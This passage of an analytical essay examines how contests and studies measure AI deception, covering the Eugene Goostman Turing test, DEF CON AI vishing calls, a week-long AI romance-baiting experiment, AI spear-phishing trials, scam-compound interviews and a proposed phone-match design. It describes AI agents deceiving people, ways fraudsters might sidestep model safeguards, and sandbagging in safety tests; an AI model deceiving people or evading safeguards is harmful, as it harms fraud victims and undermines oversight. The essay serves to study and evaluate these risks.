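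The risk also depends on how much the judges' decisions rest on opinion. Marking creativity involves far more opinion than deciding whether an employee named a web browser. Organisers could manage the conflict of interest by publishing every mark and having someone with no stake in the industry check the count.

### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

The University of Reading staged a Turing test at the Royal Society in London in June 2014, sixty years after Turing's death. The 30 judges included Robert Llewellyn, an actor who had played a robot in the television comedy *Red Dwarf*, and Lord Sharkey, who had led the campaign for Turing's posthumous pardon. Each judge tested five programs in turn, spending five minutes on each and typing to the program and a person at the same time.

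One of the programs, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, and 33 percent of the judges took it for a human. The next day, the organisers declared in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time.

The organizers had set the pass mark at more than 30 percent, the figure implied by Turing's forecast, though Turing had not meant it as a threshold. Fooling nine of the 30 judges would have been exactly 30 percent, so the program needed to fool ten. It fooled ten, and would have failed if one more judge had identified it correctly.

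The 95% confidence interval for the program's true rate of fooling judges runs from about 19 to 51 percent. A program that fooled only 25 percent of judges in the long run would fool ten or more out of 30 about one time in five. If all five programs had been that good, and their results independent, at least one would have passed about two times in three.

The character also helped. Vladimir Veselov, one of the program's creators, said that the boy could claim to know anything, but that his age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". The supposed seven-year-old at the first Loebner Prize had relied on the same excuse. When The Moscow Times (2014) asked the program "how's it going?", the program replied "I don't know how". It dismissed a question about the weather as a waste of time, as a teenager might, but gave no coherent answer when asked whether it fancied a drink.

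The first version of the announcement called the program a "supercomputer", and copies such as *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) spread the description. The university later changed the wording to "computer programme". Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) listed this error among the critics' objections, along with the complaint that the program's persona as a boy masked odd replies. New Atlas (2014) reworded its story within days because of the controversy. Another critic argued in the blog post *Chattbot Eugene passes Turing Test* (2014) that Turing had never laid down exact rules, and quoted Dennett's complaint that the test was "too much Disney and too little science".

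Kevin Warwick, who spoke for the organisers, expected some people to say that a program had passed before. He replied in the announcement that this event had involved more simultaneous comparisons than any earlier one, that the judges could talk about anything, and that John Barnden, a former head of the British AI society, had independently verified the result. The free choice of topics is a good answer to anyone who cites Weintraub's success in 1991, when the rules restricted them. Barnden's verification is a good reason to believe that the judges made those mistakes. But it doesn't make Turing's forecast a pass mark, and free conversation is a less demanding test when one of the speakers is supposedly a child.

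The organisers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* says that the program had fooled 25 percent of judges in 2008 and 29.17 percent in 2012. The 2008 figure is puzzling because only one of the twelve judges at that year's Loebner Prize chose Eugene Goostman, and 25 percent was Elbot's score. The blog post may be referring to a different count. The 2012 figure was less than one percentage point below the 30 percent threshold. Veselov said the team had since improved the program's handling of dialogue, which may explain the rise, but a program that close to the threshold would eventually cross it by luck if people kept testing it.

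Warwick also called the result "a wake-up call to cybercrime". Carpenter used the same phrase about the 2024 phone match, and DirectDefense used it about its 2025 win. The later warnings are better supported, because in both cases an AI caller had obtained something from an unsuspecting employee. The 2014 program had imitated an evasive child for a few minutes, which is very different from fraud.

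### Which results become public

Selective reporting happens when the chance that a result becomes public depends on how it turned out. Its effect on a published success rate is easy to calculate:

published rate = s × a ÷ [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

The published success rate depends on the true success rate and on the shares of successes and failures that people publicise. Suppose AI callers succeed in 10 percent of demonstrations, and the public hears about 90 percent of the successes but only 10 percent of the failures. Publicised successes and publicised failures then each make up 9 percent of all demonstrations, so the published success rate is 50 percent. Every individual report could be accurate, and readers would still think the callers succeed five times as often as they do.

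Nobody knows the values of a and b for AI phone calls, but there is a clear incentive to publicize successes, because an employee who opens a web address makes a better story than a bot that keeps asking the same question. A single account can also be selective. DirectDefense describes the opened web address as one of its "most memorable moments" but doesn't say how many of its calls failed.

Announcing a match beforehand makes a failure harder to hide. IBM could not have kept Project Debater's loss from the 800 people who had watched it. But the loser can still choose afterwards which measure to emphasise. Carpenter publicised the AI callers' narrow defeat in 2024 under a title that begins "[PROVED]", and stressed that the AIs had obtained more objectives than the humans.

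Demonstrations outside contests have no such protection. ONE Conference's *Vishing At Scale* describes a talk by a security tester who had run more than a thousand calls with human callers and was now running similar operations with AI callers against large companies and government bodies. A thousand calls is probably far more than the bots made at DEF CON. But the description acknowledges that this is "Not a controlled academic study". Targets, tools and the tester's own experience may all have changed between the human calls and the AI calls, and the speaker decides which calls the audience hears about.

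### Calls that nobody can replay

JC Carruthers told DeleteMe that, for legal reasons, "nothing is ever recorded" at the phone contest. Reporters face limits too, and McKay had to agree not to report details of the calls. Without recordings, nobody can rescore a call, measure the pauses that Wintermeyer and DirectDefense describe so differently, or have independent listeners judge whether an employee became suspicious. Carpenter's statement that none of the employees in 2024 hesitated rests on the impressions of people in the room.

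Typed contests don't have this problem, because the conversation is already a transcript. Readers of the 1991 Loebner Prize transcripts, for example, could work out how Weintraub's program produced its replies.

Even a recording wouldn't show whether an employee's answer was true. An employee may invent the name of an antivirus program to get rid of a caller, and the caller could still score the point. Only the company could check the answer, and the organisers don't contact the companies.

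In 2025 one target company, Southwest Airlines, did find out. An employee answered several questions freely and then abruptly ended the call. The organisers at first suspected that someone in the audience had warned the company. According to Wintermeyer, a member of a Southwest team explained the next day that the employee had become suspicious and raised the alarm himself. Wintermeyer later received a recording of the call, which may have been the airline's own, since some companies record their calls. The organisers' first suspicion was reasonable, because any of the 300 people listening live could have tipped off a target, and a call that ended for that reason would look like a success for the company's training.

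McKay says that the contest organisers publish reports on the results, and that in 2024 two academics listened behind the scenes to collect data. Trained listeners can count calls, refusals and answers without recording anybody. If the organisers published these counts for every team, readers could work out success rates, but nobody could check the listeners' decisions against the calls.

### The case for the shows

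Vishing calls rarely become public, so the organisers' best argument is that DEF CON lets people who train employees hear how a caller gains trust and how a well-prepared company stops the attempt.

Spectators sometimes notice things that a questionnaire would miss. At the 2026 contest, OneSource heard employees describe their security training and say they mustn't give out sensitive information. Some then told the caller which communication platform the company used, or what happened when someone stole a laptop. They knew the rule and would probably have answered a written test correctly, but they did not see that the rule applied to the call they were on. This came out only because nobody had told them the call was a test.

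The village also runs "Cold Calls", an event that could make the bots' results easier to interpret. Audience volunteers ring a stranger with no preparation. In 2025 they had five minutes and drew their questions at random. Wintermeyer saw some fail at once, for example because an IT department was unlikely to call on a Sunday, while others got their answers with time to spare. Amateurs like these could serve as a baseline for phone contests, as ELIZA did in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. If they did about as well as a bot on the same questions and similar targets, the bot's score would mostly reflect how willing people are to answer. The 2025 results can't be compared directly because the two events had different time limits and questions.

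The shows can teach with much less precision than a measurement needs. Seeing one employee open a web address is enough to teach an audience that it can happen, and the jury's opinion of the costumes doesn't affect that. But the audience in the room is narrow. JC Carruthers says that the visitors the organisers talk to are mainly security testers and people who run training programmes, so most of the public learns about the contests from reporters, podcasts and companies' blogs, which tend to pick the most striking calls. To find out whether the lesson lasts, someone would have to make test calls to the spectators a few months later and see what information they give away.

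## Whether results carry over to real fraud

A contest result is evidence about real fraud only to the extent that it would hold under the conditions criminals work in. Those conditions are different from the start. An employee who opens a web page for a DEF CON caller loses nothing, while a criminal still has to turn the same click into money.

### How a crime differs from a contest

Unlike fraud victims, people who judge an imitation contest or sign up for an experiment have agreed to hold a conversation, so the contestant never meets the many people who would ignore a stranger's message. The employees who answer DEF CON's calls have not agreed to talk either, but answering the phone is usually part of their job.

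Victims of real fraud have more to lose than the targets of a contest call. An employee who names their company's antivirus program gives up nothing of their own, whereas someone about to send their savings to a stranger has good reason to stop and check. A contest call also lasts minutes, while a romance scam can last for months, which gives the scammer more time to build trust and the victim more time to notice contradictions.

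Criminals also have some advantages that contest rules limit or take away. They can threaten people, pick any victim they like and keep trying for as long as it pays.

Contests overstate a caller's chances of success in some ways and understate them in others, and no fixed discount can convert a contest score into a success rate for real fraud.

### Attempts, success rate and loss

The damage that a fraud does depends on how often the fraudster tries, how often it works and how much each victim loses:

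harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

A contest measures, at most, how often attempts at deception succeed. The rules usually give both sides the same amount of time, so the results leave out most of AI's largest advantage, which is the number of attempts it can make.

Suppose a fraudster has $200 to spend on calls, and each victim loses $1,000. A human caller costs $5 a call and succeeds 5 percent of the time. An AI caller costs 10 cents a call and succeeds 1 percent of the time.

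human: 40 calls × 0.05 × $1,000 = $2,000

AI: 2,000 calls × 0.01 × $1,000 = $20,000

The human is five times as likely to succeed on each call and would probably win a contest. But the AI's calls cost one-fiftieth as much, so it does ten times the damage on the same budget. It would match the human's damage even with a success rate of 0.1 percent.

In practice the quantities affect one another. A phone company is more likely to block the number, or a bank to warn its customers, after 2,000 calls than after 40, and either response makes later calls less likely to succeed. A fraudster who calls everyone also reaches many people with little money. Multiplying the quantities therefore probably overstates the advantage of cheap calls, though it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to reverse the result in the example.

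### A week of texting

The deception in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) lasted much longer than in any contest. The experiment imitated romance-baiting, a scam in which someone befriends the victim by text over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

The researchers told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they were studying how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a member of the university's staff. The other was an AI agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising earlier chats. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' manuals, but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked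 the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 22 people who finished the week, 46 percent did what the AI asked and 18 percent did what the human asked. Participants also trusted the AI more, with average trust scores of 3.78 out of 5 for the AI and 3.31 for the humans (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*). They sent the AI at least 70 percent of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive". The AI could reply within minutes throughout its waking hours and restart a conversation that had gone quiet. This may explain part of its lead, and a fraudster using AI would have the same advantage.

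At the end, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI and asked which. Twenty of the 22 participants chose correctly, although Greenberg reports that only one had worked it out alone. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained real clues, though Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight, because people reinterpret odd moments once they know one partner was an AI. The AI won more trust than the staff did, but it would probably have lost to them in an imitation contest, where participants would have known from the start that one partner was a machine.

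### Ten people against four

The human partner recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve. The AI had mentioned this work two days earlier. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests might have made participants suspicious. That is a sensible reason to use two apps, but not to give the AI the same one every time. People may be more willing to do a friend a favour than to download a game. If the partners had swapped apps for half the participants, the researchers could have separated the effect of the partner from the effect of the request.

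The numbers are also small. The percentages correspond to ten and four people out of 22. Because every participant received both requests, the right comparison is within each person, and only those who installed just one of the two apps provide evidence about which partner was more persuasive.

In the best case for the AI, all four people who installed the human's game also installed the AI's app. Six people then agreed only to the AI's request, and nobody agreed only to the human's. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these six was as likely to favour one partner as the other, so the chance of a split this uneven in either direction is:

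p = 2 × (1/2)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.03

If just one person agreed only to the human's request, the split becomes seven to one:

p = 2 × (1 + 8) ÷ 2<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.07

If none of the four who installed the game installed the other app, p would be about 0.18, which misses the usual 5 percent standard. Gressel and colleagues do not give the breakdown. They describe the AI's compliance rate as "significantly higher" without naming a test or a p-value.

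They do report a test for the trust scores, a paired t-test comparing each person's two ratings. It gives p = 0.007 for overall trust and 0.004 for emotional trust. Two of the component scales, reliability and trust online, were not significant at the 5 percent level. The evidence that people trusted the AI more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they obeyed it more.

Neither percentage estimates how often a scam would work. With ten successes among 22 people, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's rate runs from about 24 to 68 percent. Ten more people enrolled but dropped out, which the researchers attributed to a lack of time or interest. A scammer would count such people as failures. The partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, and an app recommended by someone a university has vouched for is much less alarming than an investment recommended by a stranger.

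### "Human scammers"

The staff had six hours of training over two days and took part as part of their regular job. Gressel and colleagues say they lacked a real scammer's months of practice and desperate motivation, and that a criminal syndicate would probably do better. An accurate headline would have been that AI won more trust than briefly trained university staff.

In the Vice article *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, Prada (2026) wrote that the AI had competed against a "human scammer". In *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, for Accounting Today, Gaetano (2026) put the AI's advantage at 2.5 times and called the harmless app "sketchy". Greenberg claims only that AI beat "humans" in his headline, but he writes in the article that the researchers described the human partner as an expert in romance scams, which is hard to reconcile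 with six hours of training.

The claim has also become stronger in academic writing. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites the two percentages as "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators". Gressel and colleagues are partly to blame, because their abstract calls the staff "human operators" and the paper explains who they were only later.

Models have improved enormously since the experiment in early 2025, so a current model might well do better than the one in the study, but it might refuse to take part. Anthropic told Greenberg that the Claude model in the study is no longer available, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97 percent of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for money, whereas the friendly conversation before that request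 looks innocent.

In a newer test, researchers instructed several models to pose as human and then questioned them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. Claude Opus 5 never admitted it when simply asked whether it was a bot, but did when the questioner objected that the deception was unethical. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 also admitted it after that objection, and did so in fewer than half of the conversations that used the simpler question. A fraudster who uses a model for the conversation but has a person ask for the money may therefore avoid many of the safeguards.

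### Inside the scam compounds

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in the scam industry, mainly in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were trafficking survivors who had been forced to work in them, and 30 had held higher positions, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

According to these insiders, low-level workers find victims and win their trust, then hand them over to senior staff, who take the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 people, 87 percent found and befriended victims. Nearly all of that work is text chat, and much of it follows a script. Workers also screen victims early, looking for money and loneliness, and drop those who reply rarely or keep expressing doubts.

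From late 2024, the researchers asked about AI in 34 of the interviews, and all 34 people said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate messages, adjust their tone and draft replies from the chat history. One trafficking victim spoke no English and relied on ChatGPT completely. Some compounds were testing further automation, such as having one worker handle several AI-written conversations at once, but nobody described a scam in which AI did all the befriending.

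The main obstacle to automation was cost. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Compounds pay their workers little or nothing and may also demand a ransom for their release. One family paid $40,000. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, suggested to Greenberg that the syndicates "don't yet feel forced to automate".

All the insiders said that senior people at the compounds handle the final extraction of money. This stage is short, and one mistake can waste weeks of work, so managers do not trust ordinary workers with it, let alone software.

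No contest could have produced these findings, because a contest treats a person and an AI as rivals, and in the compounds they worked together. AI may have helped most by letting people deceive victims whose language they could not speak. Syndicates also compare costs when deciding whether to automate, so even an AI that beat every human opponent in a contest might not replace captive workers if they cost less. But a modest AI could become attractive if police raids made captive workers harder to keep.

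The interviews also have limits. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the 34 out of 34 may not hold for the whole industry. They took notes instead of recordings to protect the interviewees. Former workers can also describe their jobs reliably without knowing how often the scams succeeded, so the interviews provide no success rate to compare with the 46 percent.

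### Phishing by email

An email experiment can include many more people than one that requires a week of conversation. Spear phishing is phishing with a message written for a particular person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They sent each person one of four kinds of phishing email. The link was clicked by 12 percent of those who received an ordinary spam message, 54 percent of those who received an email from human experts, 54 percent of those who received an AI email, and 56 percent of those who received an AI email that a person had checked. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same figures.

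The AI and the experts tied, but with about 25 people in each group, the true difference could have been nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, whereas the AI researched each recipient and wrote to them individually.

In an earlier study by Heiding's group, click rates reached 44 percent for AI emails and 79 percent for the experts' best. Between that study and the later tie, the AI's rate rose by only about 10 points, while the human rate fell by 25. Much of the narrowing may therefore come from a weaker human comparison, although Heiding and colleagues present the tie as a sign of AI's progress.

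A much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), reached a different result. It tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's security training. About 10 percent of those who received a personalised AI email clicked on the link. A senior researcher with experience of phishing wrote individual emails to another 100 employees, and 24 percent of them clicked. The difference is too large to be luck, even with so few human-written emails. The researchers generated the AI emails with freely available models on their own computers and deliberately did little fine adjustment, so the best models of 2026 might have closed the gap.

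Czybik and colleagues also report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, from about 4 percent for generic emails. Part of that increase is because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the researchers had found nothing online. Among employees with public information, about 6 percent clicked on a generic email, so personalisation increased their rate by roughly two thirds. Yet the employees with the most information online were only about half as likely as the others to click on a personalised AI email.

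| Study | What the targets expected | The human side | AI's success | Humans' success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | a week of chat for a study of online relationships | staff with six hours of training | 46% installed an app | 18% |
| Heiding and colleagues | targeted marketing emails | one expert email for the whole group | 54% clicked | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | a phishing exercise at some point | an expert email for each person | 10% clicked | 24% |

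The AI beat the humans in one study, matched them in another and lost to them in the third. It did worse as the human side brought more expertise and effort, but this is only a pattern across three studies, which also differed in their models, tasks and targets. The pattern fits the policy debates, in which the AI's lead shrank as its opponents got better.

The trial by Czybik and colleagues also gives figures for the cost of an attempt. An AI email cost about 3 cents, so at a 10 percent click rate each click cost 30 cents. The human expert spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes per click. At $30 an hour, each click cost more than $14, nearly 50 times as much as with AI. The human would be cheaper only at a wage below about 62 cents an hour. A scam compound can pay that little, which fits what the insiders said about the cost of automation.

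These are prices per click, and both email trials ended at the click. A fraudster still needs the victim to type in a password or send money, and many people who click will do neither. Real attackers must also get past spam filters. Czybik and colleagues had the university's filter let their emails through, and Heiding and colleagues rewrote their spam message until email programs accepted it.

There is less evidence about phone calls than about email, and it comes mostly from contests and demonstrations. The email figures are a poor substitute because a caller has to respond to questions immediately, and the person who answers may find it hard to end the conversation.

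### Records of real fraud

Unlike experiments, crime records contain real losses but rarely the number of attempts. The FBI's 2025 figures work out to an average loss of about $40,000 per complaint involving AI, but they don't include the number of people who hung up. If losses rise next year, the cause could be better deception, more calls or richer victims.

A single fraud can bring in as much money as hundreds of ordinary ones. In January 2024, an employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video conference in which the finance director and other colleagues were deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people. According to Ashraf, the criminals had recorded the videos in advance. The case shows that deepfakes can help criminals steal large sums, but it is little evidence that an AI can talk someone into a transfer in a live conversation.

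AI companies can see part of what fraudsters do with their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a company in China. The company advertised the apps' members as real people, but about three quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these characters, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep chatting. The company also hired real people for live video calls and other things the AI could not do, partly to convince users that the apps were genuine.

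Less than a year earlier, the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed knew of no scam in which AI did all the befriending. The dating apps show that AI can now carry most of the conversation in a large commercial deception, although humans still did the part that required showing a face. Unlike romance-baiting, the apps earned money from the chat itself and did not need to persuade anyone to hand over their savings.

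Anthropic does not say how much users lost in total or what share of them paid. It also does not compare the characters with human staff, so the case is strong evidence about the number of attempts but weak evidence about skill. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical. It can report only the misuse it detects, mainly on its own models, so fraudsters who run downloadable models on their own computers would not appear in such a report.

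### Deceiving people who have not agreed

The most realistic test of a scam would deceive people who have not consented to the study and would take their money. No ethics board would allow that, so every legitimate test gives up some realism.

Some researchers avoid deception altogether. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked volunteers to rate how suspicious AI emails and real phishing emails looked, because testing the AI emails on the people they targeted would raise "substantial ethical concerns". Such ratings can show that an email is plausible, but people who know they are judging emails are more alert than someone hurrying through their inbox.

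Participants in Gressel and colleagues' study consented to a week of recorded chats, but not to chatting with an AI. The ethics board allowed this because the risk seemed no greater than in everyday messaging, telling participants would have ruined the experiment, no alternative without deception was available, and the researchers would explain everything afterwards and offer to delete the data. Staff checked the chats twice a day for signs of distress and found none.

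The comparison with everyday messaging is questionable because few people in everyday life meet a partner that follows a scammer's manual. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," one participant wrote after learning the truth. The researchers kept the experiment to a week partly to limit this kind of attachment. Participants would probably have grown more attached in a longer experiment, making it more like a real romance scam but also harder to justify. A longer experiment would also have shown whether trust in the AI lasts. That is uncertain because most of the persuasion in the policy conversations wore off within months.

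The employees in the German trial had not volunteered. The university's administration and staff representatives approved the exercise on their behalf and insisted that everyone be warned beforehand. Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that the warning biased their results, presumably by making people more careful. Heiding and colleagues' recruits were expecting marketing emails, which gave them a reason to be less careful than usual. Protecting participants can therefore raise or lower a click rate, and it probably accounts for some of the gap between 54 percent and 10 percent.

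DEF CON's phone contest comes closer than any of these studies to testing people who suspect nothing. Its rules limit the possible harm, but the employees do not learn afterwards that they were deceived, so someone who answered every question may later do the same for a criminal. German employees who clicked on a link, by contrast, saw a page explaining the trick and how to recognise the next one.

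## What a valid test of deceptive capability would need

A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence about the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to measure traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to AI and contrasts a model's capability with a person's height, which anyone can check with a tape measure. Researchers have to infer a capability from what a model does in particular tests.

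Tests other than staged contests also fall short. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing language models. Only about half came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. A third included a comparison with people, and 16 percent used statistical tests or gave a margin of error.

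One way to check construct validity is to compare a test's scores with scores from other tests. They should agree with scores from different tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with scores from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If the AI systems that did best in a phone contest also did best at email phishing, that would suggest the contest measures deception. If the contest ranking matched their ranking in mathematics just as closely, it might only be measuring how advanced each model was. Some evidence already suggests that passing as human and creating false beliefs need separate tests. Claude misled quiz takers more often than people did, even though nearly all the quiz takers recognised it as an AI.

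### What to settle before the first call

*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) criticizes many evaluators for never stating what they are testing before they begin. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a remedy from the social sciences. Researchers start with everything people mean by a word such as "deception" and narrow it to an explicit definition. They then turn the definition into procedures and scoring rules, and measure with those.

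Wallach and colleagues want to separate arguments about the definition from arguments about the procedure. An objection that DEF CON's rules forbid threats is about which kind of deception the contest should cover, while an objection to costume points is about how the jury measures it. Fraud victims and bank staff could contribute a lot to the first argument without knowing anything about language models.

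For a phone match, a usable claim might be: "When told to obtain a code that staff must keep from outsiders, this AI system succeeds on a single call more often than experienced voice-phishing contestants." This specifies the task, the system and the human comparison group, and doesn't extend to criminals or to conversations that last for weeks.

The organisers also need to choose one main outcome in advance, because a researcher who chooses between correct figures afterwards could make the same lead look modest or very large. In the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI led the various human groups by 4 to 8 points on the average rating. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 percent ended up supporting it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human, a lead of about 16 percentage points.

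A test report should describe the human participants as fully as the AI. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what qualifications and resources they had. Developers should also report any difference between the human test and the AI's, or explain why they tested no humans. For the 2024 phone match, this would have meant reporting that the human side was two of the contest's organisers, neither of whom had competed in its booth for almost 11 years. Readers could then judge how much the AI's lead of 17 objectives to 12 meant.

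Finally, the organisers register the analysis, including the number of calls, the statistical test and what they will do about unanswered phones.

### A phone match, redesigned

Suppose several companies with many branches agree to take part, provided the organisers explain the test to staff afterwards. Each branch receives a code that opens nothing, with an instruction not to give it to anyone outside the company. A call earns points only if the employee reads out the right code.

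Using a single harmless act means that nobody has to compare the value of different kinds of information, such as which web browser a company uses and when its security guards work. Organisers can also detect invented answers, because they know the real code. A new rule may put staff on their guard, so success rates would probably be lower than for everyday information, but this should affect all the callers alike.

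Software randomly assigns each branch on a single list to one type of caller. It does this separately within each company, so that every type of caller gets its share of a cautious company's branches. Each branch receives one call. Unlike at DEF CON, callers cannot pick a region where they expect friendly staff or ring another branch after a refusal. Branches might warn one another, so the organisers schedule all the calls to a company in random order over a day or two.

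The match then independently varies who writes the pretext and who speaks. Human teams write ten pretexts and the AI system writes ten, all from the same public information and to the same length. Human callers use human pretexts for half of their calls and the AI's for the other half, without knowing which is which, and the AI caller does the same. An ordinary match includes only two of these four combinations, humans using their own pretext and an AI using whatever pretext its team gave it.

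In a fifth type of call, used as a baseline, a person reads out a fixed request for the code, tells no false story and thanks the employee whatever the answer. If a quarter of employees give this caller the code, about a quarter of the other calls might also have succeeded without deception.

Bean and colleagues also recommend controlling for skills that a test requires but isn't meant to measure. In one of their examples, a slip in arithmetic can hide good reasoning on school mathematics problems, and giving the test-taker a calculator prevents this. In a phone contest, a slow connection can make an AI caller pause before answering, which could hide its persuasive skill. Organisers should at least record how long the pauses are. Whether they should also try to remove them depends on what the contest is meant to show, since a fraudster's AI would pause too.

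Software can check the code, but people still have to decide whether a call counts, for example when the line goes dead after a few words. A scorer who wants the AI to win could exclude its failed calls. The scorers should therefore work from numbered transcripts, because a voice might reveal whether a person or the AI made the call. (The companies would have to get their staff's consent to recording beforehand.) The style of a transcript may also reveal this, so the scorers should guess who made each call, and the organisers should publish how often they were right.

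The organisers then publish one line for every phone number on the list, including those where the person hung up at once. Each line gives the type of caller, the pretext, the time and the outcome, but not the employee's name. This full record lets anyone recalculate the result and prevents people from publicising one memorable success while leaving out the failures.

### What four success rates can show

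Each column below shows a possible outcome of the match, using invented results. In every column, the all-human callers succeed 30 percent of the time and the all-AI callers 50 percent, so an ordinary match would produce the same result in each case.

| Who wrote the pretext, who spoke | Pretext matters | Speaker matters | Both matter | Only together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, human (HH) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
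| AI, human (AH) | 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Human, AI (HA) | 30% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| AI, AI (AA) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the pretext is what matters, human callers do just as well as the AI once they have the AI's story. A company would then have reason to worry about AI-written pretexts even if no machine ever rang it. If the speaker is what matters, the AI wins even with a story that people wrote. The organisers can calculate each effect by averaging two comparisons:

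pretext effect = [(AH − HH) + (AA − HA)] ÷ 2

speaker effect = [(HA − HH) + (AA − AH)] ÷ 2

When both matter, each effect is 10 percentage points. But each is also 10 points in the last column, where the AI's pretext helps only when the AI delivers it, perhaps because the story depends on recalling dozens of details instantly. To tell these two cases apart, the organisers need the interaction, which is how much more the AI's pretext helps an AI speaker than a human one:

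interaction = (AA − HA) − (AH − HH)

This is zero when the two effects simply add up, and 20 points when the AI's pretext works only with an AI speaker.

If Carpenter is right that the humans won the 2024 match because of their plan, pretexts written by humans should do better than pretexts written by the AI, whether a human or the AI delivers them.

Telling 60 percent from 50 percent takes about 390 calls on each side of a comparison. Every call here counts towards both the speaker comparison and the pretext comparison, so 195 calls for each of the four combinations are enough. They provide 390 calls with a human speaker and 390 with an AI speaker, and the same split between the pretexts. The total is 780 calls, or 975 with the floor, which is also enough to detect an interaction of 20 points. Detecting an interaction of 10 points would take about 3,120 calls without the floor, because an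 interaction is a difference between two differences and its margin of error is twice that of either comparison.

These numbers assume that calls are independent, but 50 calls by one gifted person partly reflect that person's individual skill. The organisers should therefore arrange somewhat more calls and spread them across as many human callers as possible. Twenty people making 20 calls each would provide much better evidence about experienced callers than two people making 200 each.

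The floor can change how we interpret the result. If the plain request succeeds 25 percent of the time, the all-human callers' 30 percent is only 5 points better, a gain too small to distinguish from luck with 195 calls of each type. The AI's 50 percent is 25 points better. Reporting only that the AI beat the humans by 50 percent to 30 would hide how little the human callers improved on the plain request.

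### Getting a fair performance from the machine

Elicitation means getting a system to show what it can do, for example with better prompts, better tools or more computing time. If the organisers do it badly, they will underestimate the system. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, calls for the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result of any one attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A test of deception particularly needs the version that rarely refuses, because a model that declines to lie would otherwise score the same as one that lies badly.

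The published result should state which model the team used, how many prompts it tried, how many hours it spent and what happened to the prompts it rejected. The team should develop its setup on practice calls and then keep it unchanged during the test. Suppose it instead tried 20 prompts on 50 real targets each, and every prompt had a true success rate of 30 percent. The highest score would be about 42 percent on average by chance alone, so reporting only that prompt would overstate the success rate by about 12 points. Human callers need comparable coaching and practice, or the test will compare a well-prepared machine with unprepared people.

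The *Preparedness Framework* also lists sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than under real conditions, as a subject for research. A low score is weaker evidence of low deceptive capability if the model can recognise the test.

Good elicitation shows whether a system can deceive when told to. How often it deceives without such an instruction needs to be measured separately, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* shows. In these studies, Google DeepMind's researchers had Gemini 3 Pro try to influence people's opinions and choices. In one condition they told it to use manipulative tactics. In another they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. In the conversations about public policy, a language model detected at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, in 30.3 percent of the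 replies in the first condition and 8.8 percent in the second.

Manipulating more often did not reliably make the model more persuasive. The two conditions had similar effects on people on most measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, but the study did not randomly assign individual tactics, and the model may have used these more on people who were already resisting. Counting manipulative sentences is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people end up believing.

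The 8.8 percent figure does not measure spontaneous manipulation either, because the model still had a hidden goal. To measure that, researchers could give a model an ordinary job in which a lie would occasionally help, such as selling a product that lacks a feature the customer wants, and count its false statements. In the phone match, they could give some AI callers instructions to obtain the code that don't mention a false story, and count how many callers make one up.

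### How developers and public bodies test for manipulation

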